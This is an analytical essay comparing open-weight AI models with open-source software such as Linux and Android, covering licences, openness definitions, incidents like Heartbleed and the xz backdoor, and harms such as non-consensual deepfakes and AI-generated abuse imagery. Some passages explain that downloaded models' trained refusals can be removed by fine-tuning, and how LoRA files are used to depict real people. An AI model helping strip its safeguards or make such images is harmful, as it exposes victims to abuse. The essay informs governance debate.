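# Open-source AI and earlier open-source software: differences in harm and lessons for governance

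## What is open in Linux, Android, Firefox, Chrome and an AI model?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share under its licence. Linux, Android, Firefox and Chrome all grew out of open-source code, and they now run most of the world's servers and phones and display most of its web pages. In recent years several AI developers, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, have let anyone download their models. People usually call these models "open-source AI", or OSAI, though strictly the term means an AI system that people may freely use, study, modify and share. Most of them are open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output, but the developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on the servers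 of its developer or a licensed host, and people use it through an app or a paid interface.

Defenders of open release rely heavily on the history of open-source software. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) recount how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared his company's Llama models to Linux, which overtook closed Unix systems, and argued that open models would also be safer than closed ones. They accept only part of the comparison. How much of it holds depends first on what each technology makes public.

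### Source code, compiled programs and licences

Programmers write source code as text, with names and comments that help other programmers understand what each part is for. A tool called a compiler translates most source code into instructions that a processor can execute. The compiled program runs without the source, but it is very hard to read because the comments and most of the names are gone. Anyone who wants to change it must first work out what many thousands of instructions do. With the source, they can edit a line and compile again. Makers of closed software usually ship only the compiled program.

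Software needs a licence to be open, even if its source code is public, because copyright otherwise reserves copying and modification to the author. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, set out ten criteria for such licences in *The Open Source Definition* (2006). Anyone may sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection without paying a royalty (1). The source code must be available in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, without deliberate obfuscation (2). People may modify the program and distribute the result under the same terms (3), although the licence may require them to use a different name or keep their changes in separate patch files (4). The licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (5), or against fields of endeavour such as business or genetic research (6). The rights apply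 to everyone who receives a copy, with no further licence needed (7), and do not depend on the program being part of a particular product (8). The licence may not restrict other software distributed with it (9), and none of its terms may depend on a particular technology or style of interface (10).

Under criteria 5 and 6, an open-source licence cannot forbid use by an army, a surveillance firm or a fraudster, though criminal law can still punish the fraudster.

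Open-source licences differ in what they require of people who distribute the code. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it on the same terms. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache require little more than credit to the original developers, so a company can build a closed product on top of the code. Chrome and the versions of Android on most phones are built this way.

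### Four projects, two of them with a closed layer

Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which divides memory and processor time among programs and controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. It is licensed under the GPL, so a company that sells devices with a modified kernel must offer its customers the modified source code.

Firefox is a web browser that Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation with a subsidiary company, launched in 2004 from code that Netscape had made open source in 1998. Its licence is a milder form of copyleft that covers changes to Firefox's own files but not new files that someone adds.

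Google's browser, Chrome, followed in 2008. Chrome is proprietary, though people often describe it as open source. Google builds it from Chromium, an open-source project whose code Google publishes largely under a permissive licence, and adds its brand, its automatic updater, components for playing copy-protected video and its own terms of service. Other companies also build browsers from Chromium, such as Microsoft Edge and Brave.

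Android is also only partly open source. Google's phone operating system, on sale since 2008, runs on a modified Linux kernel, and the Android Open Source Project publishes the base mostly under the Apache licence. Most phones sold as Android add proprietary Google software: the Play Store, Maps, and Google Play services, a background program that many apps depend on for notifications, location and sign-in. Manufacturers need a separate agreement with Google to include these. Amazon's Fire tablets run on the open base without them. Google also decides most of what enters the open-source code behind both Android and Chrome, although the licences let others modify their own copies.

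### The parts of an AI model

A language model, the sort of model behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how large they are, and how they connect. An outsider with only the architecture can train a model of the same design, but has to start from random numbers. Developers of open-weight models publish the architecture because nobody could run the weights without it.

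The weights fill in the plan. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in September 2024, has 1.23 billion of them. Someone who has downloaded weights can run the model on private hardware, copy it, shrink it by storing each number less precisely, and examine its internal activity. The same person can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A program feeds the model an example, computes a single number L for how far the output lies from the desired one, and works out for each weight w which direction of change would reduce L. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction:

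w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Repeating the step over enough examples can turn a general model into one that writes lyrics in the style of Stephen Sondheim, an example from Nobel and colleagues.

Training code is ordinary software that cleans and filters the data and runs the training. Its settings record many of the developer's choices. Outsiders can read the code to learn how the model was made or, if they have enough computing power, run it on other data.

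Outsiders who have the training data can search it for private or illegal material, trace a model's behaviour to its origin, and train a new model from scratch, none of which they can do with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Olmo, a language model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released with its full dataset and saved copies from intermediate stages of training. Researchers inserted new facts into the data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them. Nobel and colleagues note that chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve" may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders who lack the data can only make an educated guess.

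Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. They can add others when they run the model on their own servers, where they can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts. Only the trained refusals are always included when someone downloads the model, and whoever runs it can remove them by fine-tuning. A developer may also publish a filter, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

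### Weights compared with a compiled program

Weights look more like a compiled program than like source code. An automatic process produces them from other material that isn't needed to run them, and a person who opens the file sees numbers with no names or comments. Training also loses information. Nobel and colleagues call it a lossy compression of the data and compare the result to a cake, from which nobody can confidently infer the ingredients and the baking process.

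Someone who holds a model's weights has much more power to change the model than someone who holds a compiled browser has to change the browser. Changing a compiled program without its source takes a specialist who understands the particular instructions involved. Fine-tuning a model takes only examples of the wanted behaviour and a standard procedure, with no understanding of individual weights. It is less precise than editing source code, however. A programmer can alter one line and reason about the effect, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once, sometimes with side effects on other behaviour.

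On these grounds, Nobel and colleagues deny that anyone can fork an open-weight model (take a copy and develop it independently in a new direction). They argue that an outsider with Llama 2 could never have built the next leading model from it, because more than minor changes require the original data. This seems a little too strong. According to the model card, the documentation published with the model, Meta made *Llama-3.2-1B* partly by pruning, which cuts pieces out of a larger network, and by training on the outputs of two bigger Llama models. Outsiders who have a large model's weights can use the same techniques, and can even train a network of a different design on the large model's outputs. They would still have to find their own text, of which Meta used up to nine trillion tokens (word fragments).

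### The Open Source AI Definition and the quarrel over data

Criterion 2 of the software definition requires a program to be available in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. The Open Source Initiative says that when it took up AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system. It answered in October 2024 with the Open Source AI Definition, which starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the definition requires a developer to release the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share,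 and list where others can obtain the public and purchasable parts, but does not have to release the dataset itself.

Data was the main point of disagreement throughout, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel et al., 2026) describes the disagreement as unresolved. Some hold that data plays the role of source code, since the weights encode its statistical properties. Others argue that publishing all the data can be unlawful or wrong because of privacy, consent and copyright. Mozilla defended the compromise, arguing that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work.

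Both positions have trouble with confidential training data. If a model was trained on a hospital's confidential records, even an excellent description of those records will not let an outsider rebuild it, so the promise of a "substantially equivalent" system depends on the outsider finding similar records. Under the strict rule, no model trained on confidential records could be called open source, even if its makers released everything else. Supporters of the strict rule also tend to underrate the practical argument that most people who adapt models do so by fine-tuning the weights, so for their purposes the weights are already the preferred form.

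Leading developers have mostly failed to meet even the compromise. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The finding covers only prominent models, and some others do meet the standard. Olmo comes with its data, and so does a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. DeepSeek's R1 is more typical. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek released the weights and training methods but not the data, which in January 2025 put R1 in Class III, the lowest of the Model Openness Framework's three grades.

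### A dated example: the Llama 3.2 licence

Meta has long called its Llama models open source, but the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a popular open-weight licence, breaks criteria 5 and 6 of the ten. It breaks criterion 5 by restricting who may use the models. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. The acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence, also withholds the rights to Llama 3.2's multimodal models (those that take in images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the European Union. The same policy breaks criterion 6 by banning military and nuclear uses, the operation of critical infrastructure and many other activities, some of them legal.

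Criterion 2 is the deepest failure. Meta describes the training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

Other criteria require some judgement. The licence grants royalty-free copying and distribution, which satisfies criterion 1 for everyone it covers. It permits derived works, as criterion 3 requires, but the use policy prohibits modifications that remove safety measures. Criterion 4 lets an author require modified versions to take a different name, whereas Meta requires the name of any published model trained with Llama or its outputs to begin with "Llama". The text does not appear to restrict unrelated software distributed alongside the model (criterion 9).

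Nobel and colleagues count criteria 7 and 8 as satisfied and find a breach of criterion 10, but the wording of the licence suggests otherwise. A very large company that receives a copy needs a further licence from Meta, which criterion 7 excludes. The 700-million rule does not apply to anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product, so a recipient's rights depend on how Llama is packaged, which is covered by criterion 8. Criterion 10 is about technologies and interfaces, and the packaging rule mentions neither.

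Meta could have fixed most of these defects by redrafting its licence, as Nobel and colleagues observe, but redrafting would not supply the missing data. Other developers have since broadly moved towards more permissive licences. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report carry a licence the Initiative has approved for software. So by 2026 the legal permissions on a leading open-weight model may be as generous as those on Chromium, while the materials used to build it remain private.

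### Judging openness component by component

That split between permission and materials is one instance of a broader argument in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma. The article argues that the question "open or closed?" made sense for software because one component, the source code, carried nearly all the value. Governments could use access to the code as a stand-in when they bought software, examined monopolies or assigned liability. An AI system has no such single component. The digital-policy group Open Future sees a consensus on three key elements (data, code and parameters), but the article lists eight: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), operational records and controls, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open, and opening one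 may serve one public aim while damaging another. The article criticises both the American government's 2024 report on open models and the EU's AI Act for considering little beyond weights. It also warns that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes a ban on open models thinkable, a threat that open-source software as a whole never seriously faced.

The approach is a clear improvement for questions about scrutiny and competition, because missing data and code limit what outsiders can do. It helps less with misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime needs the weights, software to run them and a computer, but not the training data, so regulators have a reason to focus on weights. The article also overstates the contrast with software. Chrome and Android already combine open and closed parts, and a purchaser who asked only whether Android was open would have missed that the Play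 Store is closed.

Even when a developer publishes everything, building an AI model takes far more computing hardware than building earlier open-source software. A desktop computer can compile the Linux kernel in minutes or hours. Meta reports that training Llama 3.2 1B took 370,000 hours on high-end H100 chips, equivalent to running a single chip for 42 years. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that is about $740,000. Llama 3.2 1B is one of the smallest models in its family, and this figure excludes the cost of the larger models it learned from.

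The hardware needed to run an open model varies enormously. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.2 1B takes up about 2.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported that the largest Chinese open model in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of at least eighteen chips of the kind Meta used. According to the same article, among models of known size on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website for publishing and downloading models), those with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent. Downloads understate the reach of the big models, which many people use through hosting companies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models,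 Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights.

| | What the developer publishes | Who can rebuild it | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | All source code, under the GPL | Anyone | Decades of programmers' work; compiling takes minutes to hours on one computer | Negligible; runs on very cheap devices |
| Firefox | Browser source code, under a mild copyleft licence | Anyone, though Mozilla restricts the name and logo | Decades of work; compiling takes an hour or a few | An ordinary computer or phone |
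| Chrome | Source of Chromium, but not Google's additions | Anyone can build Chromium; only Google can build Chrome | Many years of work, largely at Google's expense; compiling takes hours | An ordinary computer or phone |
| Android | Source of the base system, but not Google's apps and services | Anyone can build the base; a working phone also needs drivers, often closed, from chip makers | Many years of work; compiling takes hours on a strong workstation | A cheap phone |
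| Typical open-weight model | Weights, architecture and code to run them; seldom the data | Nobody outside the developer, without the data | 370,000 chip-hours for Llama 3.2 1B; far more for leading models | From a laptop to a rack of specialised chips |

These differences do not settle whether the models are more dangerous than the software. That depends partly on how much damage each technology has done or could do, and how much of it open release adds. The technologies may also differ in the kind of harm they cause. A browser mostly hurts people through faults, when it does something its user did not intend, while a model can also hurt them by doing exactly what a malicious user wants. The practical question is which ways of governing Linux, Android, Firefox and Chromium, from patches and public review to licences and legal exemptions, still work when people are copying a file of weights.

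## What harm did earlier open-source software do?

Open-source software has hurt people through its faults and through malicious use. The faults that matter most here are vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit. Harm from faults is much better documented than harm from malicious use, because researchers can scan the internet for faulty software and count it. Three of the best-known cases began in small components, not in the Linux kernel or the browsers. Thousands of larger programs include these components, which a handful of volunteers often maintain.

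### Heartbleed (2014)

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. From March 2012 it supported "heartbeat" messages, which one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the recipient sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one, so an attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The fix added the missing check.

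The fault went unnoticed for two years. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. OpenSSL announced it on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable then. The range is wide because many large sites patched within hours, before anyone had scanned them. The upper figure covers every site that supported heartbeat messages on an affected type of server, while the lower one covers only those that also offered other features new to the faulty version. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found heartbeat messages enabled on 17.5 per cent of encrypted sites. These sites used about half a million certificates, the digital documents used to verify a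 site's identity.

The losses from Heartbleed are harder to establish, because an attack left no trace in a server's ordinary logs. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attack before the announcement. The first attempt came 21.5 hours after it. The stored traffic covered only certain months, so they cannot rule out an earlier attack on a few chosen targets. Canada's tax agency reported that 900 people's social insurance numbers were stolen. A security firm also blamed Heartbleed for the theft of 4.5 million patient records from Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain.

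### Log4Shell (2021)

Java programs use Log4j, another open-source component, to keep records of what happens while they run. In July 2013 its volunteer maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, accepted a feature for looking up data stored elsewhere. As a side effect, an attacker who could get a program to log a certain line of text, for instance by typing it into a login box, could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Nobody reported the problem for more than eight years, until an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba did on 24 November 2021.

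The main official account, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), estimates that the Log4j fault potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices. The board, an American government panel, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, but the estimate is rough because nobody has a list of the products that contain Log4j. Five days after the fault became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. Ransomware gangs, state-backed hackers and people hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency all used it.

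Yet the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure and concluded, "somewhat surprisingly", that attackers had exploited the fault less than many experts predicted. It was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations do not record such attacks and reporting is mostly voluntary. The effort spent on repairs is easier to see. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on them, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person.

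### The xz backdoor (2024)

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but somebody planted the xz backdoor on purpose. Aeva Black of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stressed this difference in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024).

XZ Utils is a compression package that many Linux systems include, and one volunteer had maintained it since 2009. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) uses the project's records to reconstruct how an attacker added a backdoor to it. Someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a small first change in October 2021 and spent the next two years doing useful work, much of it on documentation and translations. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and took over the releases. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. They hid the backdoor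 in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public code repository. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key bypass the login of OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to control servers remotely.

Jia Tan released the first backdoored version of xz on 24 February 2024. Less than five weeks later, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to xz. Freund wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the backdoored versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

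How much damage the xz backdoor might have done is guesswork. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. That figure shows how widely xz had spread, but it is a poor guide to how many servers the attacker could have entered, because the backdoor needed a particular combination of processor, system software and OpenSSH. In CISA's commentary *Lessons from XZ Utils*, Cable and Black warned that the next attack might not end so luckily.

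### Similar failures in closed software

Closed software has a comparable record. Seven months after Heartbleed, Microsoft patched a fault in Windows' encryption component that had been in every version since Windows 95 and had gone unnoticed for 19 years. It was potentially worse than Heartbleed, because attackers could use it to run their own code. In 2017 a security team at Google found that Cloudflare's in-house software had been leaking fragments of its customers' private data into web pages. Cloudflare counted more than 18 million leaks.

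The nearest equivalent to the xz attack is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company that sells closed-source network-management software. *Closing the Chain* (2025) analyses it alongside Log4j and xz. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, inserted a backdoor into an official SolarWinds update. Roughly 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers used it to break into several federal agencies. They went undetected for most of the year and did far more damage than the xz attacker. Notorious cases like these cannot show whether open or closed software fails more often, but they do show that keeping source code private does not prevent decades-old faults or planted ones.

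### Malware on Android

The most common danger on phones is an app designed to cause harm. Android allows sideloading, which means installing apps from outside Google's official store, Google Play. Manufacturers can also sell devices that run Android's open-source base without any of Google's protections.

Google scans Android devices for what it calls potentially harmful applications. In the first three quarters of 2018, it found at least one on 0.08 per cent of devices that used only Google Play and on about 0.68 per cent of those that also used other sources, according to its *Introducing the Android Ecosystem Security Transparency Report* (2018). Even the lower rate would come to two million of the 2.5 billion Android devices then in use.

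An independent study found a much worse problem. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from 12 million devices running a large company's security software. Between June and September 2019, 10 to 24 per cent of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how many antivirus programs had to flag an app for it to count. The researchers used a broader category than Google's, including apps that mainly show abusive advertising, and counted all the unwanted apps encountered over the four months. Even so, they concluded that Android was no better than Windows in this respect.

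They also found that sideloading is riskier but accounts for a minority of unwanted apps. Of the apps people installed from Google Play, 0.6 per cent were unwanted, against 3.2 per cent from other stores and 3.8 per cent from web downloads. But people got 87 per cent of their apps from Google Play, so it supplied 67 per cent of the unwanted ones. Risk varied greatly among the other stores, and Amazon's was almost as safe as Google's.

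The latest figures count malicious apps rather than infected phones. Google identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store in 2025 and blocked 266 million risky installations. The German technology site heise online, in *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*, gives earlier totals of 13 million for 2024 and 5 million for 2023. The rise probably overstates the growth in harm, because criminals can produce many versions of the same app and better scanning finds more of them.

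The gap Google reports between its store and other sources has also grown. In August, Google (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised this to over 90 times. The 2026 announcement gives neither the counts nor the method, and Google used the figure to justify a rule that gives it more control over sideloading. Kotzias and colleagues found a ratio of about five between other stores and Google Play. Google's *Android ecosystem security* page, where the company publishes infection rates, now charts only harmful apps that came from Google Play, so its data can't be used to compare Google Play with other sources.

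The clearest harm from Android's openness involves devices that Google never certified. Google says that a criminal network called BadBox 2.0 controlled more than 10 million of them, all running Android's open-source base. Criminals installed malware on the devices before they reached buyers, then used them for crimes including advertising fraud, which took money from advertisers who didn't own the devices.

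### Did publishing attack tools help attackers or defenders?

Some open-source software exists to break into computers. The best-known example is Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. It collects working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of particular vulnerabilities, and lets a user run one against a chosen computer with a few commands. Security teams use it to test their own systems, and criminals use it too.

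People who publish exploit tools argue that skilled attackers already have their own, and that a working exploit pushes companies to patch the flaw and lets administrators check that the patch worked. Critics reply that the tools help people who could not have written an exploit themselves. Both effects are real, and the two sides disagree about which is larger.

Traffic after Heartbleed gives the publishers some support. Durumeric and colleagues recorded 5,948 attempts to exploit the fault on the networks they watched. Two thirds came from two public websites that let anyone test whether a server was vulnerable. Seven attackers succeeded, against twelve computers. The evidence from Log4Shell is more mixed. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites one company that traced much of the earliest activity to security firms and researchers. It also cites Akamai, which attributed 57 per cent of the first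 week's activity to known malicious actors. Defenders also struggled to tell the well-meant scanning from real attacks.

Durumeric and colleagues also adapted an open-source scanner to detect Heartbleed without reading private memory. They published their version and used it to find servers that were still vulnerable three weeks after the announcement. In an experiment, they randomly divided the operators' contact addresses into two groups and wrote to one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of the second, a relative increase of 47 per cent. This is good evidence for publishing tools that find faults, but weaker evidence for publishing exploits, because the scanner could not be used to steal data.

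The worst harm followed when criminals published attack code. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to lock more than 200,000 Windows computers worldwide. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

The Mirai malware takes over routers, cameras and similar devices, most of which run Linux, and combines them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Its makers posted the source code online in 2016, and other criminals have built on it ever since. Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai, was one of four that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted in March 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the four had taken over more than three million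 devices and carried out record-breaking attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, their operators sold access to other criminals, and the targets included internet addresses belonging to the Defense Department.

None of these episodes isolates the effect of a published tool, because attackers can already learn where to look from the announcement of a fault, or even from a patch. Log4j's developers worked on their patch in public, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable, though unproven, that outsiders had discovered the fault by reading a test version. The cases do suggest that publication favours whoever acts faster. Within a day of the Heartbleed announcement, all but five of the hundred most popular websites were safe. But the owner of a cheap camera may never install a patch, and the manufacturer may never make one.

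### Encryption, anonymity and criminal servers

Open-source encryption protects bank payments and private messages, and it protects criminals' messages equally well. Ransomware gangs also use it to encrypt victims' files, then demand payment to unlock them. People have long feared such misuse, and in the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption.

Tor, an open-source system that grew out of US Navy research, hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several volunteers' computers. It can also hide where a website is located. Dissidents and journalists rely on it, and so did Silk Road, an online drug market that operated from 2011 to 2013. American prosecutors said that well over 100,000 people bought drugs and other illegal goods there. Investigators identified Silk Road's founder even though it used Tor, partly through an old forum post that contained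 his email address.

The total harm from software that conceals its users is very hard to estimate, because the software also conceals how many of them are criminals. For Heartbleed, by contrast, a scan could count the vulnerable servers. It is also unclear how many of the crimes would have happened without the software. A fault in such software can also do harm by exposing people who need to hide. Durumeric and colleagues found that 48 per cent of Tor's relays were still vulnerable three days after the Heartbleed announcement.

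Criminals also run fraudulent websites and control botnets from Linux servers. This is only weak evidence that Linux contributes to the harm, because most operators of legitimate servers use it too. Linux provides the same general service to everyone, and a fraudster could switch to another operating system without much trouble.

### Who was hurt, and what could be undone

| Case | Who was hurt | Scale | Could the damage be undone? |
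|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Website operators and their users | 24–55% of popular encrypted sites vulnerable (estimate); total losses unknown | Operators could patch servers, but not recover stolen data |
| Log4Shell | Organisations running Java software, and their customers | Hundreds of millions of devices potentially affected (estimate) | Slowly and incompletely |
| xz backdoor | No known victims, apart from the maintainers who had to clean up | Mostly test editions of Linux | Almost entirely |
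| Android malware | Phone owners; also advertisers, in the case of BadBox | 0.08–0.68% of devices (Google, 2018); 10–24% on a broader measure (2019) | Owners can usually delete the app, but may not recover stolen money |
| Mirai and its descendants | Mainly the targets of attacks, who did not own the hijacked devices | Over three million devices in four botnets (2026) | Police can seize servers, but the code remains public |
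| Encryption and anonymity software | Victims of the crimes it helps conceal | No reliable total | Depends on the crime; the software remains available |

When faults in open-source software caused harm, the first victims were mostly organisations that had chosen to run the software, so they had a reason to repair it and were able to. The targets of a botnet also have a reason to want the hijacked devices repaired, but they can't do it themselves because the devices belong to other people.

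Repairing software does not always end the danger either. A thief who had copied a site's private key through Heartbleed could keep impersonating the site after the patch, unless the operator also replaced the key and cancelled the old certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 per cent of the sites that did so kept the same key. Large businesses were not much more careful. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that, among vulnerable certificates of the type that requires the strictest identity checks, operators had still not replaced 67 per cent or cancelled 88 per cent weeks later.

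Log4Shell has lasted because so many products contain a copy of Log4j, often without their owners' knowledge. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. By contrast, Debian went back to an older version of xz on the day Freund alerted it to the backdoor, which had not yet reached the stable releases that most servers run.

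## What harm have open-weight models done, and how severe could it become?

People have already done serious harm with open-weight models by making fake sexual images, most of them of women and girls. Criminals and state hackers have used open-weight models too, but those cases are poorly documented, and often nobody knows which model the attackers ran. The gravest harms that critics fear, above all a biological attack, have not happened. The case for expecting them is based on tests of what models can do, which are weaker evidence than records of actual harm.

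### Sexual images made without consent

An image model turns a written description into a picture. Someone who downloads one and runs it at home avoids the filters that closed providers apply. The best-known image models with open weights are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

Neither can draw a reliable likeness of most private individuals. Users get round this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original grid of weights W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is then added to it:

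W(new) = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the user trains only 16,000 numbers in total. These fit in a small file that works with anyone's copy of the base model, and people share such files on model hubs.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a hub for image models, for every model variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five were LoRA files. Some of the people they depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these were meant to depict an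 identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted a woman.

These figures count tools, not pictures or victims. One person may download dozens of variants, and each variant can produce any number of pictures, not all of them sexual. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and had no way to count the images other people made. Their data also missed files that circulate privately.

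Any harm people do with LoRA files depends on a model that somebody released, because a LoRA file is useless without the weights it modifies. Civitai stopped hosting models of real people in May 2025, partly under pressure from payment companies, but it could not recall the copies that users already had.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

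The news site bdnews24 reported that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 4,500 in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). The monthly rate has therefore almost tripled. According to the IWF, some of the images show children under two.

AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The IWF's totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, as its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains, so part of the increase in videos may reflect a change in how analysts search. But much more capable open video models also appeared in 2025, and analysts cannot see what offenders keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks.

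How much of this imagery comes from open weights is less certain. The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders", but it bases this on its analysts' reading of offenders' forums, not on a count by model. In support of the claim, some forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the operator might trace them. One forum offered 202 custom models in December 2025, some of them trained on pictures of identified victims. However, members of these forums are unusually careful about anonymity, so other offenders may use different tools.

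Schoolchildren who make fake nudes of their classmates often use "nudify" apps, which need only an ordinary photograph. In a Spanish case in 2023, twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. The makers of such apps seldom disclose which model they use. Many probably use open models, since the large closed providers forbid this use, but nobody has established what share do.

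British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

Even a few thousand images can seriously harm the people in them. The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and she is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained LoRA files on the old pictures of her and offer the files for free, so strangers can generate scenes of abuse that never took place.

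### Fraud

Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, clone voices and fake faces on video calls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes such misuse as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. The report covers general-purpose AI as a whole, and there is no credible estimate of the money lost through misuse of open-weight models alone.

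The best-known loss came in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call on which fraudsters had faked senior colleagues. Investigators have not publicly named the software, and it is rarely possible to tell from a finished video which model produced it, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model was involved.

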